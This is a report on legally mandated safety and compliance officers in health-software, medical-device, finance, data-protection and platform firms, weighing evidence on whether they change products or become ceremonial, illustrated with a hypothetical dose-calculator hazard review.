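# Legally required clinical and compliance officers in technology and health firms: what they change, and what this implies for AI laboratories

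## The roles the law requires and the powers that come with them

In several fields, firms must appoint a named expert to look after safety or legal compliance. The obligation can come from a law, a binding standard or a settlement with a regulator, and this report calls all such posts required roles. In England, a company that makes hospital software must have a clinical safety officer. A company that sells medical devices in the European Union needs a person responsible for regulatory compliance, and a registered investment adviser in the United States needs a chief compliance officer. Organisations that handle a lot of personal data often need a data protection officer, and the largest online platforms need a compliance department with its own head.

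People disagree about whether a firm's products change when the law makes it appoint an expert. Some think a clinician or lawyer on staff catches dangers that the engineers would have missed. A more cynical view is that the firm hires someone, files the documents and ships what it was going to ship anyway. Others accept that products have become safer in some fields but credit outside regulators, who can keep a product off the market. The question also matters for AI laboratories, because some proposals would require them to employ safety staff in much the same way.

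### Why legislators ask for a named person

Regulators see little of what happens inside a firm. An inspector might visit for a few days and read what the firm has chosen to write down, while the people who build the product make many small decisions that are never recorded. A government could hire far more inspectors, but requiring the firm to employ its own officer costs the state less, and the officer is there all year.

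European officials give similar reasons for their own rules. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), written by representatives of the member states, states that the device role exists so that a qualified person inside the manufacturer supervises how it makes its devices and tracks them after sale. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the European Union's law on online platforms, the *Digital Services Act* (2022), states that very large platforms should have compliance staff who are independent of the operating side and know enough to monitor it, because these platforms run complex systems that present risks to society.

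Naming an officer also tells the regulator whom to question, whereas a letter to the company may be answered by nobody in particular. The named officer will find it hard to claim that the matter belonged to another department. The US federal rule *Designation of chief compliance officer for security-based swap dealers* (eCFR) requires American dealers in these swaps, a type of derivative, to name their chief compliance officer on their registration form. Device makers in Europe must register their officer in Eudamed, the EU's device database.

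An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the officer works for the firm they are supposed to check. The managers who want to release a product on schedule may also set the officer's bonus. Some laws therefore specify whom the officer reports to and when the firm may dismiss the officer, but the strength of these rules varies widely.

### Where each role comes from

Two standards for health software in England require a clinical safety officer (CSO). DCB0129 applies to the companies that make the software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, general practices and other care organisations that use it, so one product can have a CSO at the supplier and another at the hospital. According to NHS England, which leads the health service there, the CSO must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The CSO carries out or oversees the safety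 assessment and reviews its two main documents, the hazard log and the safety case. The hazard log is a running record of the ways the product could harm patients, with the risk rating and safeguards for each. The safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use.

Health and care bodies must still only "have regard to" DCB0129 and DCB0160, according to the background paper to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This means they have to take the standards into account and should have a good reason for departing from them. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, nevertheless calls DCB0129 "legally required". Parliament has passed stronger powers. A duty to comply replaced the duty to have regard on 7 July 2025, and since 5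 February 2026 the law has also allowed such a duty for IT suppliers. The current versions of the standards date from 2018 and remain under the old duty, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

For now, buyers are the main enforcers of DCB0129. Before deploying a product, a hospital has to assess whether the supplier has met the standard, and a supplier that fails loses the NHS as a customer. This gives suppliers a real commercial reason to comply, though its strength depends on how carefully the hospital checks.

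Whether an algorithm comes with a CSO may also depend on where it is installed. According to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), the English standards cover a drug-interaction checker inside a hospital's prescribing system but not the software inside an insulin pump. They exclude software as a medical device (a program that performs a medical function by itself) if it stands alone, outside any health IT system, even when the NHS uses it. Manufacturers of the excluded products follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which calls for a suitable clinician on the risk team but not a CSO. These manufacturers need not show the hospital their full risk file.

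The European counterpart is the person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC). Article 15 of the European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to have at least one within their organisation. Micro and small firms may instead contract with an outsider who is permanently available to them. The role is open to a wider range of people than the English one, including engineers, lawyers, and people with no degree but four years' experience in regulatory affairs or quality management. It may open further, because the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 to remove the detailed qualification requirements, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

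American financial law is much terser. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*. Every investment adviser registered with the SEC must write policies to prevent violations of securities law, review them at least once a year and designate a chief compliance officer (CCO). Rule 206(4)-7, as given in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices*, has only one sentence on the officer, which requires the adviser to pick an individual under its own supervision to be responsible for administering the policies. The SEC can require more, as in its rule for swap dealers, which expressly requires the CCO to report to the board or to the dealer's senior officer.

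Legal settlements can also require a compliance officer. A drug company or hospital chain that settles a fraud case with the US government often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which usually requires it to appoint one. Each company negotiates its own agreement, so there is no single legal text to compare with those for other roles. These agreements have also influenced companies that never signed one. In The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), a study based on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American corporations, one general counsel recalls that several early companies set up compliance departments while resolving a major mishap. Others copied them, until a big company without such a department was expected to explain why.

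The data protection officer (DPO) role comes from Articles 37 to 39 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation. Public authorities must appoint one, as must organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records. The platform role is similar but covers far fewer firms. It comes from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

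### What the officers may and may not do

An officer's reporting line is the person or body that the officer answers to and that sets the officer's pay and can dismiss them. Statutes mostly specify whom the officer answers to, not who sets their pay. Stop authority is the power to block or delay a release unless someone more senior overrules the decision on the record. If no record is required, a manager can reject an objection in conversation without any regulator or court learning that the officer raised it.

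| Role | Who must appoint | Qualifications | Tasks | Stop authority | Reporting line | Protection from dismissal | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO (England) | Makers of health IT; care organisations that deploy it | Senior registered clinician with risk management training | Oversee the risk assessment; review hazard log and safety case; give clinical sign-off | Sign-off, with no express power to block a release | None in NHS England's guide | None in the guide | None in the guide; top management stays accountable |
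| PRRC (EU) | Device makers; EU representatives of foreign makers | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | Ensure checks before release, technical documents, monitoring after sale and incident reports | None in express terms | None | No disadvantage for doing the job properly | None in Article 15 |
| CCO (US investment advisers) | Advisers registered with the SEC | None beyond being under the adviser's supervision | Administer the compliance policies | None | None | None | None in the rule; general securities law applies |
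| DPO (EU) | Public authorities; organisations with large-scale monitoring or sensitive data | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | Advise; monitor compliance; deal with the regulator | None | Highest level of management | No dismissal or penalty for performing the tasks | None in Articles 37 to 39 |
| Head of compliance (EU platforms) | Very large online platforms and search engines | Necessary knowledge, experience and ability | Monitor compliance; cooperate with regulators; warn of risks | None; may raise concerns | Management body | Removal only with the management body's prior approval | None in Article 41 |

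The stop authority column is nearly empty. These officers have many duties, some of them heavy, but almost no express power to hold a product back.

The CSO comes closest to having stop authority, because the supplier needs clinical sign-off. If a CSO refuses, the supplier has no proper safety documents to show the hospital. This gives the CSO some leverage but not the authority to stop the supplier, because the guide has no procedure for a refusal. The supplier could argue, wait, or look for a more agreeable clinician, and nobody would have to write down why.

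The PRRC must ensure that someone has appropriately checked a device's conformity before release. The Medical Device Coordination Group interprets this duty narrowly. Under its guidance, which is not legally binding, the PRRC confirms that the device went through the manufacturer's own procedures, for instance by auditing or sampling files, while the manufacturer remains responsible for showing that the device conforms. The manufacturer should involve the PRRC in whatever processes it considers relevant. A PRRC who cannot meet the obligations should inform the manufacturer, which may itself be causing the problem.

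None of the laws in the table gives one person both a say over product releases and guaranteed access to the people who run the firm. The officers closest to the product, the CSO and the PRRC, have no reporting line in these texts. The officers at platforms and in data protection report directly to top management, but they advise and warn and do not sign off releases. The investment adviser's CCO has neither release powers nor guaranteed access to management.

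The protections against dismissal are also narrower than they sound. The DPO and the PRRC are protected only against dismissal for doing their jobs, so a firm could still dismiss them by citing another reason. A platform can remove its head of compliance only if the management body agrees, which stops an executive from acting alone but does little for an officer whose dispute is with the management body itself.

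In England, an organisation's top management is accountable for clinical safety. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide from the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, says it is a common mistake to believe that the CSO is personally accountable. Safehand has some interest in putting it that way, since its business includes clinical safety, but the principle is reasonable. Whoever has the power to release the product should answer for releasing it, and a clinician who won't be blamed may find it easier to record an unwelcome risk. The drawback is that top management can listen to the CSO and accept the risk anyway.

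NHS England held a public consultation on the two standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. It asked whether the requirement for a CSO should remain, whether the role needs further definition, and whether people who are not registered professionals should be able to hold it. It also asked what support CSOs most need and listed "protected time for safety activities" as one of the options, which suggests that some CSOs lack that time.

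An officer with few powers listed in the table may still have influence. Many people in firms get their way without a formal veto because colleagues trust them or the chief executive takes their calls. An officer with formal powers can also have little influence. The Practice says that "titles and reporting lines do not equate to power and influence," and one compliance officer in the study, formerly a deputy to the general counsel, thought a chief executive would keep listening to the general counsel whatever the organisation chart showed. Other interviewees described colleagues who were afraid to invite them to meetings. An officer whom the law has made independent may be the last to hear about a problem, and compliance officers in the study said they relied on employees confiding in them early.

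The usual argument for independence supports the opposite conclusion. Company lawyers have a duty to defend the company and may prefer to keep misconduct quiet, so an officer who reports to them needs a separate route to the board. The study can't settle the question because its sample was small and not random, it was designed to generate hypotheses, and a general counsel has an obvious interest in keeping control of compliance. But it does give a good reason to look beyond the reporting line column to what officers achieve.

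### Three levels of effect

People who say that a required role "works" can mean any of three things. The least demanding is that someone with the right qualifications holds the post. The next is that the officer assesses the risks, keeps the records and trains the staff. The most demanding is that the officer changes the firm's decisions, so that it redesigns a feature, delays a release, narrows the stated use or drops the product when it otherwise would not have.

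Suppose a supplier is about to release a prescribing screen that lists two drugs with similar names one above the other. Its CSO is a registered pharmacist with the proper training. The CSO does the job well, noticing that a tired doctor could click on the wrong drug, entering the hazard in the log and rating the risk. The supplier now has to respond. It could separate the two names, or it could release the screen unchanged and write that hospitals should train their staff to take care.

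DCB0129 permits that second response. A maker may pass some safeguards on to the hospital as long as it tells the hospital about them, as Shahidipour explains, and the hospital must then assess them and put them in place. This is sometimes sensible, because only the hospital knows how its wards operate. But the log would show a hazard, a rating and a safeguard either way, so someone who read only the log could not tell whether the CSO had altered the product.

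Evidence of filled posts and finished documents therefore cannot show whether a firm would have built something different without the officer. Such evidence is attractive because it is easy to collect. An inspector can ask for the CV and certificates of the person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC). The Medical Device Coordination Group reminds PRRCs that the presence of a document doesn't show that it meets the rules, and it does not accept experience limited to the administrative handling of documents as a qualification for the post. But even a conscientious check of the files shows only that the firm followed its procedures.

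The lower levels still matter. An officer who has never opened the risk file is unlikely to improve the product, so a survey that finds vacant posts or missing safety cases is strong evidence against the role. Good results at those levels are weaker evidence in its favour, because they show only that the officer had a chance to improve the product.

It is hard to observe which decisions an officer changed, so estimates of the officer's effect can be too low or too high. Some of an officer's best work may leave no trace, because an engineer who knows that the CSO will object to a design never proposes it. An officer can also get credit for a change that had another cause. The supplier, for example, may have fixed the screen because a hospital threatened to cancel the contract. Firms that already care about safety may also hire stronger officers and give them more freedom to act, so differences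 between firms with strong and weak officers may come from the firms rather than the officers. The most useful evidence would be a record of what the firm planned before the officer spoke and what it released afterwards, or a change in the law that forced similar firms to appoint an officer at different times.

An officer might also change a decision for the worse, by delaying a product that would have helped patients or adding so many warnings to a screen that doctors click through all of them. If an officer did change a product, whether the change did any good is a separate question.

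## The case that a required expert changes the product

Supporters of required roles point out that people within a company disagree. An engineer may already think a screen in the product is dangerous but have lost the argument to a colleague with a sales target. If the law then requires the firm to hire a safety expert, the engineer gains an ally with an official role, and the expert has a reason to be present when others decide what to build.

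In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Christine Parker, an Australian scholar of regulation, describes a company that lets the values of the society around it affect its decisions. Compliance professionals, in-house lawyers and environmental managers bring those values into the company. Spender's (2002) review of the book summarises why companies may obey the law even when the profit from breaking it exceeds the likely fine. They also care about their legitimacy and about bad publicity, and some influential people inside them want to behave responsibly for its own sake. Over time, some violations become almost unthinkable, and people stop weighing the profit against the fine.

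Under this theory, Parker (2021) explains in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, these insiders can succeed only where the state supervises the firm's internal system. A firm must first commit to responding, then acquire the specialised skills, and then make the purpose part of its ordinary work, with outsiders pressing it at every stage. A law that requires an officer mostly provides the skills. Parker also concedes that governments and scholars often adopted the theory without the strong state and active public it depends on, so regulators ended up approving each firm's own plan for managing its risks.

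Top managers tend to leave compliance staff to reconcile business with the law, and the staff can then settle any conflict quietly. In *The Open Corporation*, Parker urges them to use the conflict to make the firm criticise itself. For a CSO who finds a confusing screen, this would mean taking it back to the product team, who might change it, instead of just writing a line about staff training.

There are four ways in which this could work, and each needs different things to be true.

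### Noticing what the engineers missed

Even after an engineer has checked a dosing formula and found the arithmetic correct, a nurse may see that somebody on a night shift will misread the screen. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists hazard workshops, where the two can discuss such problems, among the activities that a CSO may run or oversee. NHS England also tells developers to start managing clinical risk at the earliest stage of development. Starting early matters because moving a button on a sketch takes almost no work, while moving it the week before launch may delay the launch.

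The best descriptions of experts working this closely with product teams come from privacy. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how large companies handle personal data. *The Modern Privacy Function* (Mulligan and Bamberger) reports almost 100 interviews with leading privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in five countries. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) reports that in some of the American firms, privacy staff sat inside each business unit, took part in its decisions and helped design new products and services. One chief privacy officer had 20 people working only on privacy and directed 300 more in the business units.

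A German data protection officer recalled writing fifteen guidelines and policies in a single day early in the job. They had "absolutely no effect" because nobody was there to put them into practice. So the expert needs colleagues who can carry out policies, as well as knowledge, and needs to see the design while the team can still change it.

The SEC also worried that a chief compliance officer (CCO) could be too far from decisions when it wrote its 2003 compliance rules. It considered requiring every investment fund to have a CCO who worked for nobody else. But most funds have no employees and leave the daily work to an outside adviser. The SEC feared that a CCO with no job at the adviser would depend on information filtered through the adviser's senior managers, who would be unlikely to ask an outsider about a decision they were still making. It allowed the CCO to work for the adviser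 and looked for other ways to protect the CCO's independence.

The privacy interviews are good evidence that an expert can influence design, but weaker evidence that a legal requirement produces such experts. Bamberger and Mulligan chose people whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and they warn that the results don't generalise to firms broadly. They also spoke to engineers and managers in the same firms and read internal documents, so they didn't rely only on the officers' accounts of their own importance. But the American firms had built up their privacy departments without a general privacy law requiring it. The interviews therefore suggest that a company may benefit greatly from a strong privacy officer if it wants one, but they are little evidence of what happens when a company appoints one because it must.

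Germany is the more useful case because its law already required many companies to have a data protection officer (DPO). According to Bamberger and Mulligan, this requirement was enough to create an office with some influence in many firms, though far from all. The officers became powerful only later, when new laws on disclosing data breaches and a series of public scandals worried their bosses, even though the statute had hardly changed. One officer guessed that more than half of companies had no internal DPO, since regulators seldom punished them for it.

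### Forcing a conversation before release

Suppose a product launches on Monday and its safety case still needs the signature of the clinical safety officer (CSO). Somebody has to send the CSO the documents, and the CSO may ask why the screen has no upper limit on the dose. The product manager can argue or agree, but has to answer a question that might never have come up if the signature weren't required.

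The SEC had seen firms overrule experts whose agreement they did not need. Some investors were "market timing" mutual funds, trading in and out quickly at the expense of the funds' long-term investors. Compliance staff and portfolio managers at some advisers noticed this and raised it, but the advisers let the trading continue because they had other business with those investors. The SEC thought that these staff may have had no access to the funds' directors, or may have felt unable to approach them after their own bosses had overruled them.

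The SEC's rule for funds is much stronger than its one-sentence rule for investment advisers. A fund's board must approve the appointment and pay of the chief compliance officer (CCO), and only the board can remove the CCO. The CCO gives the board a written report every year and meets the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. The rule also forbids the fund's managers and its adviser from coercing or misleading the CCO. These protections let the CCO take a disagreement to people with the power to settle it, although the CCO still can't stop a transaction alone.

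In England, some software suppliers face a second check after their own CSO has signed. Under *Clinical Safety*, NHS England's requirements for suppliers that go through its assurance process, NHS England's clinical safety group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" once the product has passed all the assessments, including a review of its safety documents. A supplier that knows a second group of clinicians will read those documents has less reason to pressure its own CSO.

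A signature has this effect only if the firm needs it before release and the officer has time to read what they are signing. The matter must also be open to judgement, because an officer who signs a checklist has little to discuss. This may explain an odd result in Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground*. Privacy management was strongest in Germany and the United States, where the privacy rules were more ambiguous, while firms in rule-bound France and Spain drifted towards compliance processes. The American officers said that vague law made their bosses rely on them because nobody could simply look up the answer. DCB0129 leaves a good deal to the CSO's judgement, including how likely a hazard is, so in this respect it should strengthen the CSO's influence.

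### Giving the expert something to lose

A product manager who signs a false safety report might lose a job, whereas a nurse or doctor who signs one might lose the right to practise. Supporters of the role think this risk to the CSO's professional registration discourages lying.

Registration also makes it easier for the expert to work elsewhere. A pharmacist who falls out with a software company can go back to working in a pharmacy, so refusing to sign is less frightening for them than for a manager whose whole career is in the company.

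The SEC made a similar argument about fund chief compliance officers, who have no licence to lose. It said that one who failed to tell the board about a serious violation "would also risk her career", because another board would be unlikely to approve her. This risk deters her only if the other board would learn of the failure.

Clinicians too face punishment only if they are found out. For a CSO who signs falsely, that requires somebody to open the file, probably after a patient has been harmed, and show that the CSO knew better. It would be fairly easy to prove that a CSO had invented a test result, but much harder to prove dishonesty in one who rated an accident as unlikely when a more cautious colleague would have called it fairly likely. The threat of punishment should therefore prevent outright fraud better than it prevents wishful thinking, which is probably the more common problem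 in a company trying to meet a deadline.

The CSO may also be unsure how much they personally risk by signing. The NHS's *Make your service clinically safe* calls the CSO "accountable for clinical safety", whereas Safehand places accountability with top management. A CSO who accepts Safehand's view has less to fear from signing.

### Giving people someone to call

Before 2003, a fund might have had compliance staff at its adviser, its administrator and several other companies, and its board heard from them only through those companies' managers. The SEC wanted one person who could monitor compliance at all of these companies and whom SEC examiners could contact.

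German DPOs used their contact with regulators to gain influence within their companies. When managers refused to accept advice, one officer took them to a meeting with the data protection authority. Another met the main authorities two or three times a year to tell them about products the company planned to launch, so the company learned of any objections while it could still change the product. No German statute gave these officers a veto, but a regulator's objections may have been nearly as effective.

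Those meetings may also have served to protect the company from criticism. One officer told Bamberger and Mulligan that an authority's acceptance would be "a very good support in the public discussion later on". A company can consult a regulator early to improve the product or to have an answer ready for press criticism, and the officer's diary would look the same either way. The managers also kept the final say; another officer said that the business was "relatively free to decide also against our recommendations".

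Colleagues also need someone to call. A tester who sees a dangerous default setting and knows the CSO by name can report it without going through two layers of management. But the tester has to believe that the CSO will act on the warning and won't reveal who reported it. A regulator who gets a call needs the staff and authority to respond.

### A dose calculator that confuses units

Suppose a supplier is adding a dose calculator to a hospital's prescribing system. The doctor types in a dose per kilogram of body weight and picks the unit from a menu, which defaults to milligrams. For a 60-kilogram patient, the doctor wants 5 micrograms per kilogram, or 300 micrograms in total. If the doctor types 5 but forgets to change the unit, the calculator returns 300 milligrams, a thousand times too much.

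DCB0129 applies because the calculator sits inside a health IT system. The supplier's CSO holds a workshop with the engineers and a few clinicians to look for hazards. The engineers have tested the formula and it works. A nurse points out that doctors use both units in the same shift and that nobody reads a menu that is already filled in. In the hazard log, the CSO records a patient overdose as the hazard and the menu starting on the wrong unit as its cause.

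The team now scores the risk. All the scores in this example are illustrative. The team rates the severity as "major", the NHS severity scale's class for the death of a single patient. They have no accident data for estimating likelihood because nobody has used the calculator yet. The product manager proposes "low" because a pharmacist will catch the mistake. The CSO, who has worked nights without a pharmacist on the ward, argues for "medium". They settle on medium. Combining severity and likelihood in a grid called the risk matrix gives an overall rating of 3 out of 5, which the team agrees is too high to leave as it is.

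The cheapest fix is to ask hospitals to train their staff. A warning message is nearly as cheap, but doctors already see a lot of warnings and may ignore another. The CSO wants to remove the menu, have the software take the correct unit for each drug from a database, and set a maximum dose that the doctor cannot exceed. The engineers say this will take three more weeks, so if the managers agree, the CSO will have changed the product and delayed its release.

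The new design brings a new hazard. If someone enters the wrong unit in the database, the calculator will be wrong for every patient who gets that drug. Harm to several patients can put a hazard in a higher severity class than the same harm to one, so the new hazard may at first look worse than the old one. The CSO asks for a second person to check each drug's entry, and the team adds the check to the log.

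Then they score the original hazard again. Severity stays at "major" because an overdose could still kill someone. In a test, clinicians tried to enter the wrong unit and could not, so likelihood falls to "very low" and the rating drops to 2. The CSO has to decide whether the test was good enough, because a test by five engineers in a quiet office would be poor evidence about a busy ward.

The last steps are to write the safety case and release the calculator. Under NHS England guidance, the supplier must share the safety case report with the hospital. The hospital's own CSO then looks for local problems, such as a drug stocked in an unusual strength.

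| Step | Illustrative result | Can the CSO alter the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Wrong unit gives 1,000 times the dose | Yes, if the team is still designing the screen |
| Score the risk | Major, medium likelihood: 3 out of 5 | Indirectly, because a high score calls for a response |
| Choose a safeguard | Unit fixed for each drug; maximum dose | Yes, if the managers accept the extra three weeks |
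| Score it again | Major, very low likelihood: 2 out of 5 | Yes, by rejecting a poor test |
| Write the safety case | Hazards, safeguards and test results | No, the CSO only records the design |
| Sign off and release | Calculator goes to the hospital | Only by refusing to sign |

Most of the CSO's chances to change the design come early. If the supplier had called in the CSO only after finishing the calculator, the CSO could have produced the same log and an equally tidy safety case, but the menu would probably still default to milligrams.

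### What the records should contain if this view is right

In the background paper to its review of the standards, NHS England credits the standards with thousands of trained CSOs and calls them instrumental in "identifying and mitigating clinical risks". However, the paper doesn't report how many designs CSOs changed, and the people trained could all have arrived too late to affect a design.

If a required expert changes the product, some hazard logs should contain dated design changes. For the calculator, version 1 of the log would show a menu that defaults to milligrams, an entry a few days later would record the CSO's objection, and a later version would show the unit fixed for each drug. Suppliers that go through NHS England's assurance process ought to have such logs. A newer version of NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a log to track each hazard from detection to monitoring,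 with version control or timestamps.

At least one document has a trace of this kind. PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) concerns a standard for recording what nursing care a patient needs. The first draft was finished on 7 September 2023, the CSO reviewed it the next day, and by 12 September it had been updated after the CSO's feedback on the hazard log. The CSO approved that version on 29 September. The expert's feedback changed the safety report within a week, but the document's history doesn't show whether the standard itself changed too.

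Concentric Health, which makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment, publishes a template safety case for hospitals that use it. The template lists 14 hazards, six moderate and eight low, and concludes that no further safeguards are needed. A finished summary like this doesn't show whether a clinical safety officer (CSO) made the company redesign anything to reach that conclusion, which only earlier versions of the hazard log could show.

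A firm whose CSO has real influence will also sometimes delay a release for a safety reason, and its project plan should show the old date, the new date and the hazard that caused the change. Such delays would be more convincing evidence than statistical comparisons between firms with strong and weak officers, because they connect a particular objection to a particular decision.

There should also be some recorded refusals, though perhaps not many. Over hundreds of releases at dozens of companies, some managers will have pushed ahead too far, and at least a few CSOs should have written down that they would not sign. Supporters could explain any number of files with no refusals by saying that engineers fix problems before a respected CSO has to refuse, but then the early versions of the logs should show many changes.

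## The case that the role becomes ceremonial

Sceptics doubt that many hazard logs contain such changes. They expect most firms to fill the post, keep the files in order and make decisions as they did before, a pattern called ceremonial compliance. This can happen without anyone lying. The CSO may be a capable, hard-working clinician, and the managers may sincerely believe that hiring one has made the product safer.

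### Why a firm might want an officer it ignores

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that an organisation may have a personnel department or a safety programme because society expects one of any properly run organisation, rather than because it helps to get the work done. They called these expectations myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that the department achieves anything. An organisation that meets them finds it easier to get loans, customers and staff, and one that doesn't looks negligent. For example, a "No Smoking" sign helps to protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

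The department can then get in the way of the work, because a general safety rule suits some products badly and costs money to follow. Refusing to follow the rule would make the organisation look negligent, and admitting that the department is only for show would stop it reassuring anybody. Meyer and Rowan thought the stable solution was to keep the department but loosen its connection to the work, which they called decoupling. Managers leave the subject to professionals and stop looking closely, goals become vague, and awkward figures go unseen. They wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates.

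Inspections could expose the gap between the officer's formal role and actual work, so the organisation tries to keep them few and shallow, and outsiders often cooperate. An accrediting agency can accept a credential in minutes, whereas finding out what its holder does might take weeks and cause a dispute. A hospital takes the same short cut when it only reads a supplier's safety case and checks the clinical safety officer's certificates.

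Supporters of the CSO role point out that the officer could lose a professional licence. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, hiring a licensed professional is also one way managers excuse themselves from checking the work. A manager can quickly end a discussion by saying that the firm's pharmacist has dealt with the matter.

Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud. People who believe in the arrangement may work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good. They used argument and examples to explain how ceremony could arise, but didn't measure how often it does.

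### How courts came to accept the posts

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied how employers respond to pressure that comes from a law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves how to comply, and many created new offices and posts. *Organizations and Law*, a summary of her 1992 article by Talking About Organizations, lists three features of a law that produce this response: its terms are ambiguous, it regulates procedures, and its enforcement is weak. When one employer's arrangement survived a court challenge, others were likely to copy it.

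*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how judges began to treat employers' policies and offices as evidence of compliance. Employers had in effect helped to write the test that judges applied to them. Edelman and four colleagues had earlier studied this deference in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from a policy or an office that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the policy or office was any good. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power or when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as the employer's intentions.

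*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which used the same data, found that judges who deferred were also much more likely to rule for the employer. The pattern was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it is hard to explain by sympathy for business. But some of the pattern may arise because judges who already think the employer is innocent mention its policies to support the ruling.

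When courts defer to a company's complaint procedure, a policy meant to bring harassment to the company's attention can become a reason to treat it as unaware. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) gives the example of *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets*, in which an employee had complained informally about harassment to three managers. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the company could not be presumed to know of it, because the employee hadn't used the complaint channels named in its well-publicised policy.

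Employers chose to create these offices, since none of the discrimination statutes explicitly required them. The rules do require a clinical safety officer, so a supplier that appoints one has complied with part of them before the officer does any work.

### A compliance programme that anyone can imitate

Krawiec, an American law professor, argued that firms can easily copy the outward signs of a good compliance programme. One of her examples is the US sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991. A court multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the organisation was. An effective compliance programme, which must include senior staff responsible for overseeing it, can cut the fine by up to 60%. The judge has to decide whether the programme was effective after it has failed to prevent at least one crime. The judge can check the code of conduct,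 the training records and the officer's job title much more easily than how many other crimes the programme prevented.

Businesses helped shape these guidelines. In the 1980s, after a whistleblower revealed fraud and overbilling by defence contractors, 55 contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and ethics officers, largely to fend off federal regulators. Their representatives later testified to the commission that wrote the guidelines, and the result closely resembled the contractors' agreement. Some in the trade called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991", a nickname implying that they created work for consultants.

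Very few convicted organisations got the discount; Krawiec counted two between 1994 and 2001. Yet in a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. Firms may have adopted compliance programmes as a precaution in case they were convicted, and prosecutors also took the programmes into account informally.

Krawiec thought that most managers sincerely want to obey the law, but she objected that the system treats them much like those who don't. A dishonest firm can buy a compliance programme and carry on as before, while an honest firm has to buy the same programme, even if it doesn't need it, in case an employee one day breaks the law.

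She found only three large studies that tested whether programmes of this kind reduce lawbreaking, and none showed that they did. One compared the ethics codes of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. The most recent, by Marie McKendall and two colleagues, found that firms with more of the recommended elements had no fewer violations of workplace safety law overall, and had more wilful and repeated ones. The researchers speculated that some firms used their programmes to hide managers' involvement. It seems at least as likely that firms in trouble with safety inspectors expanded their compliance programmes in response.

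The McKendall study covered every element of the recommended programme except the appointment of a specific person to take charge of it. So it is decent evidence against relying on codes and training, but it didn't test whether appointing an officer helps.

### When to expect ceremony

These writers broadly agree on four conditions that make the role more likely to become ceremonial. The first is a vague duty, which lets the firm choose an interpretation that costs little to follow. The second is an outcome that is hard to measure. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, whose defects are harder to show. The third is that doing the job properly would reduce revenue, especially, as Krawiec notes, if managers enjoy the gains from misconduct while others bear most of the losses. The fourth is an inspector who looks only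 at documents.

DCB0129 comes uncomfortably close to meeting all four conditions. The CSO has wide discretion in judging how likely an accident is, and nothing is recorded when a patient escapes harm. A redesign can delay a sale. The hospital receives a safety case report, but its staff need not have attended the supplier's design meetings.

Vagueness is the doubtful item on the list, because Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers were strongest where the law was ambiguous. This can be reconciled with Edelman's finding, because what managers want from the person who interprets a vague law depends on how much they fear getting caught. If they have little to fear, they can settle for the least demanding interpretation. Edelman was writing about laws with weak enforcement, whereas the German privacy officers gained power once their bosses were worried.

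### Two looks inside firms

The clearest case of a decoupled programme comes from American life insurance. In *The Dangers of Decoupling*, MacLean and Behnam (2010) studied a large firm whose compliance programme was separate from the way it sold its products. Deceptive sales practices were widespread despite the programme. They link the decoupling to how legitimate people thought the programme was, and to misconduct becoming an established part of the business.

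A later study suggests that the problem is not confined to one insurer. MacLean, Litzky and Holderness's *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk* examined 182 professionals in pharmaceuticals and financial services. Where firms had adopted an ethics programme without really putting it into practice, people were more likely to regard the programme as illegitimate, to feel that their employer had failed to meet its obligations to them, to be cynical and to behave unethically. If hollow programmes cause these reactions, they may do active harm, because staff learn from them that the firm doesn't mean what it writes down. But cynical employees may also judge any programme harshly. And because the insurer had a known scandal, we can't tell from its case how many insurers with equally detached programmes sold their policies honestly.

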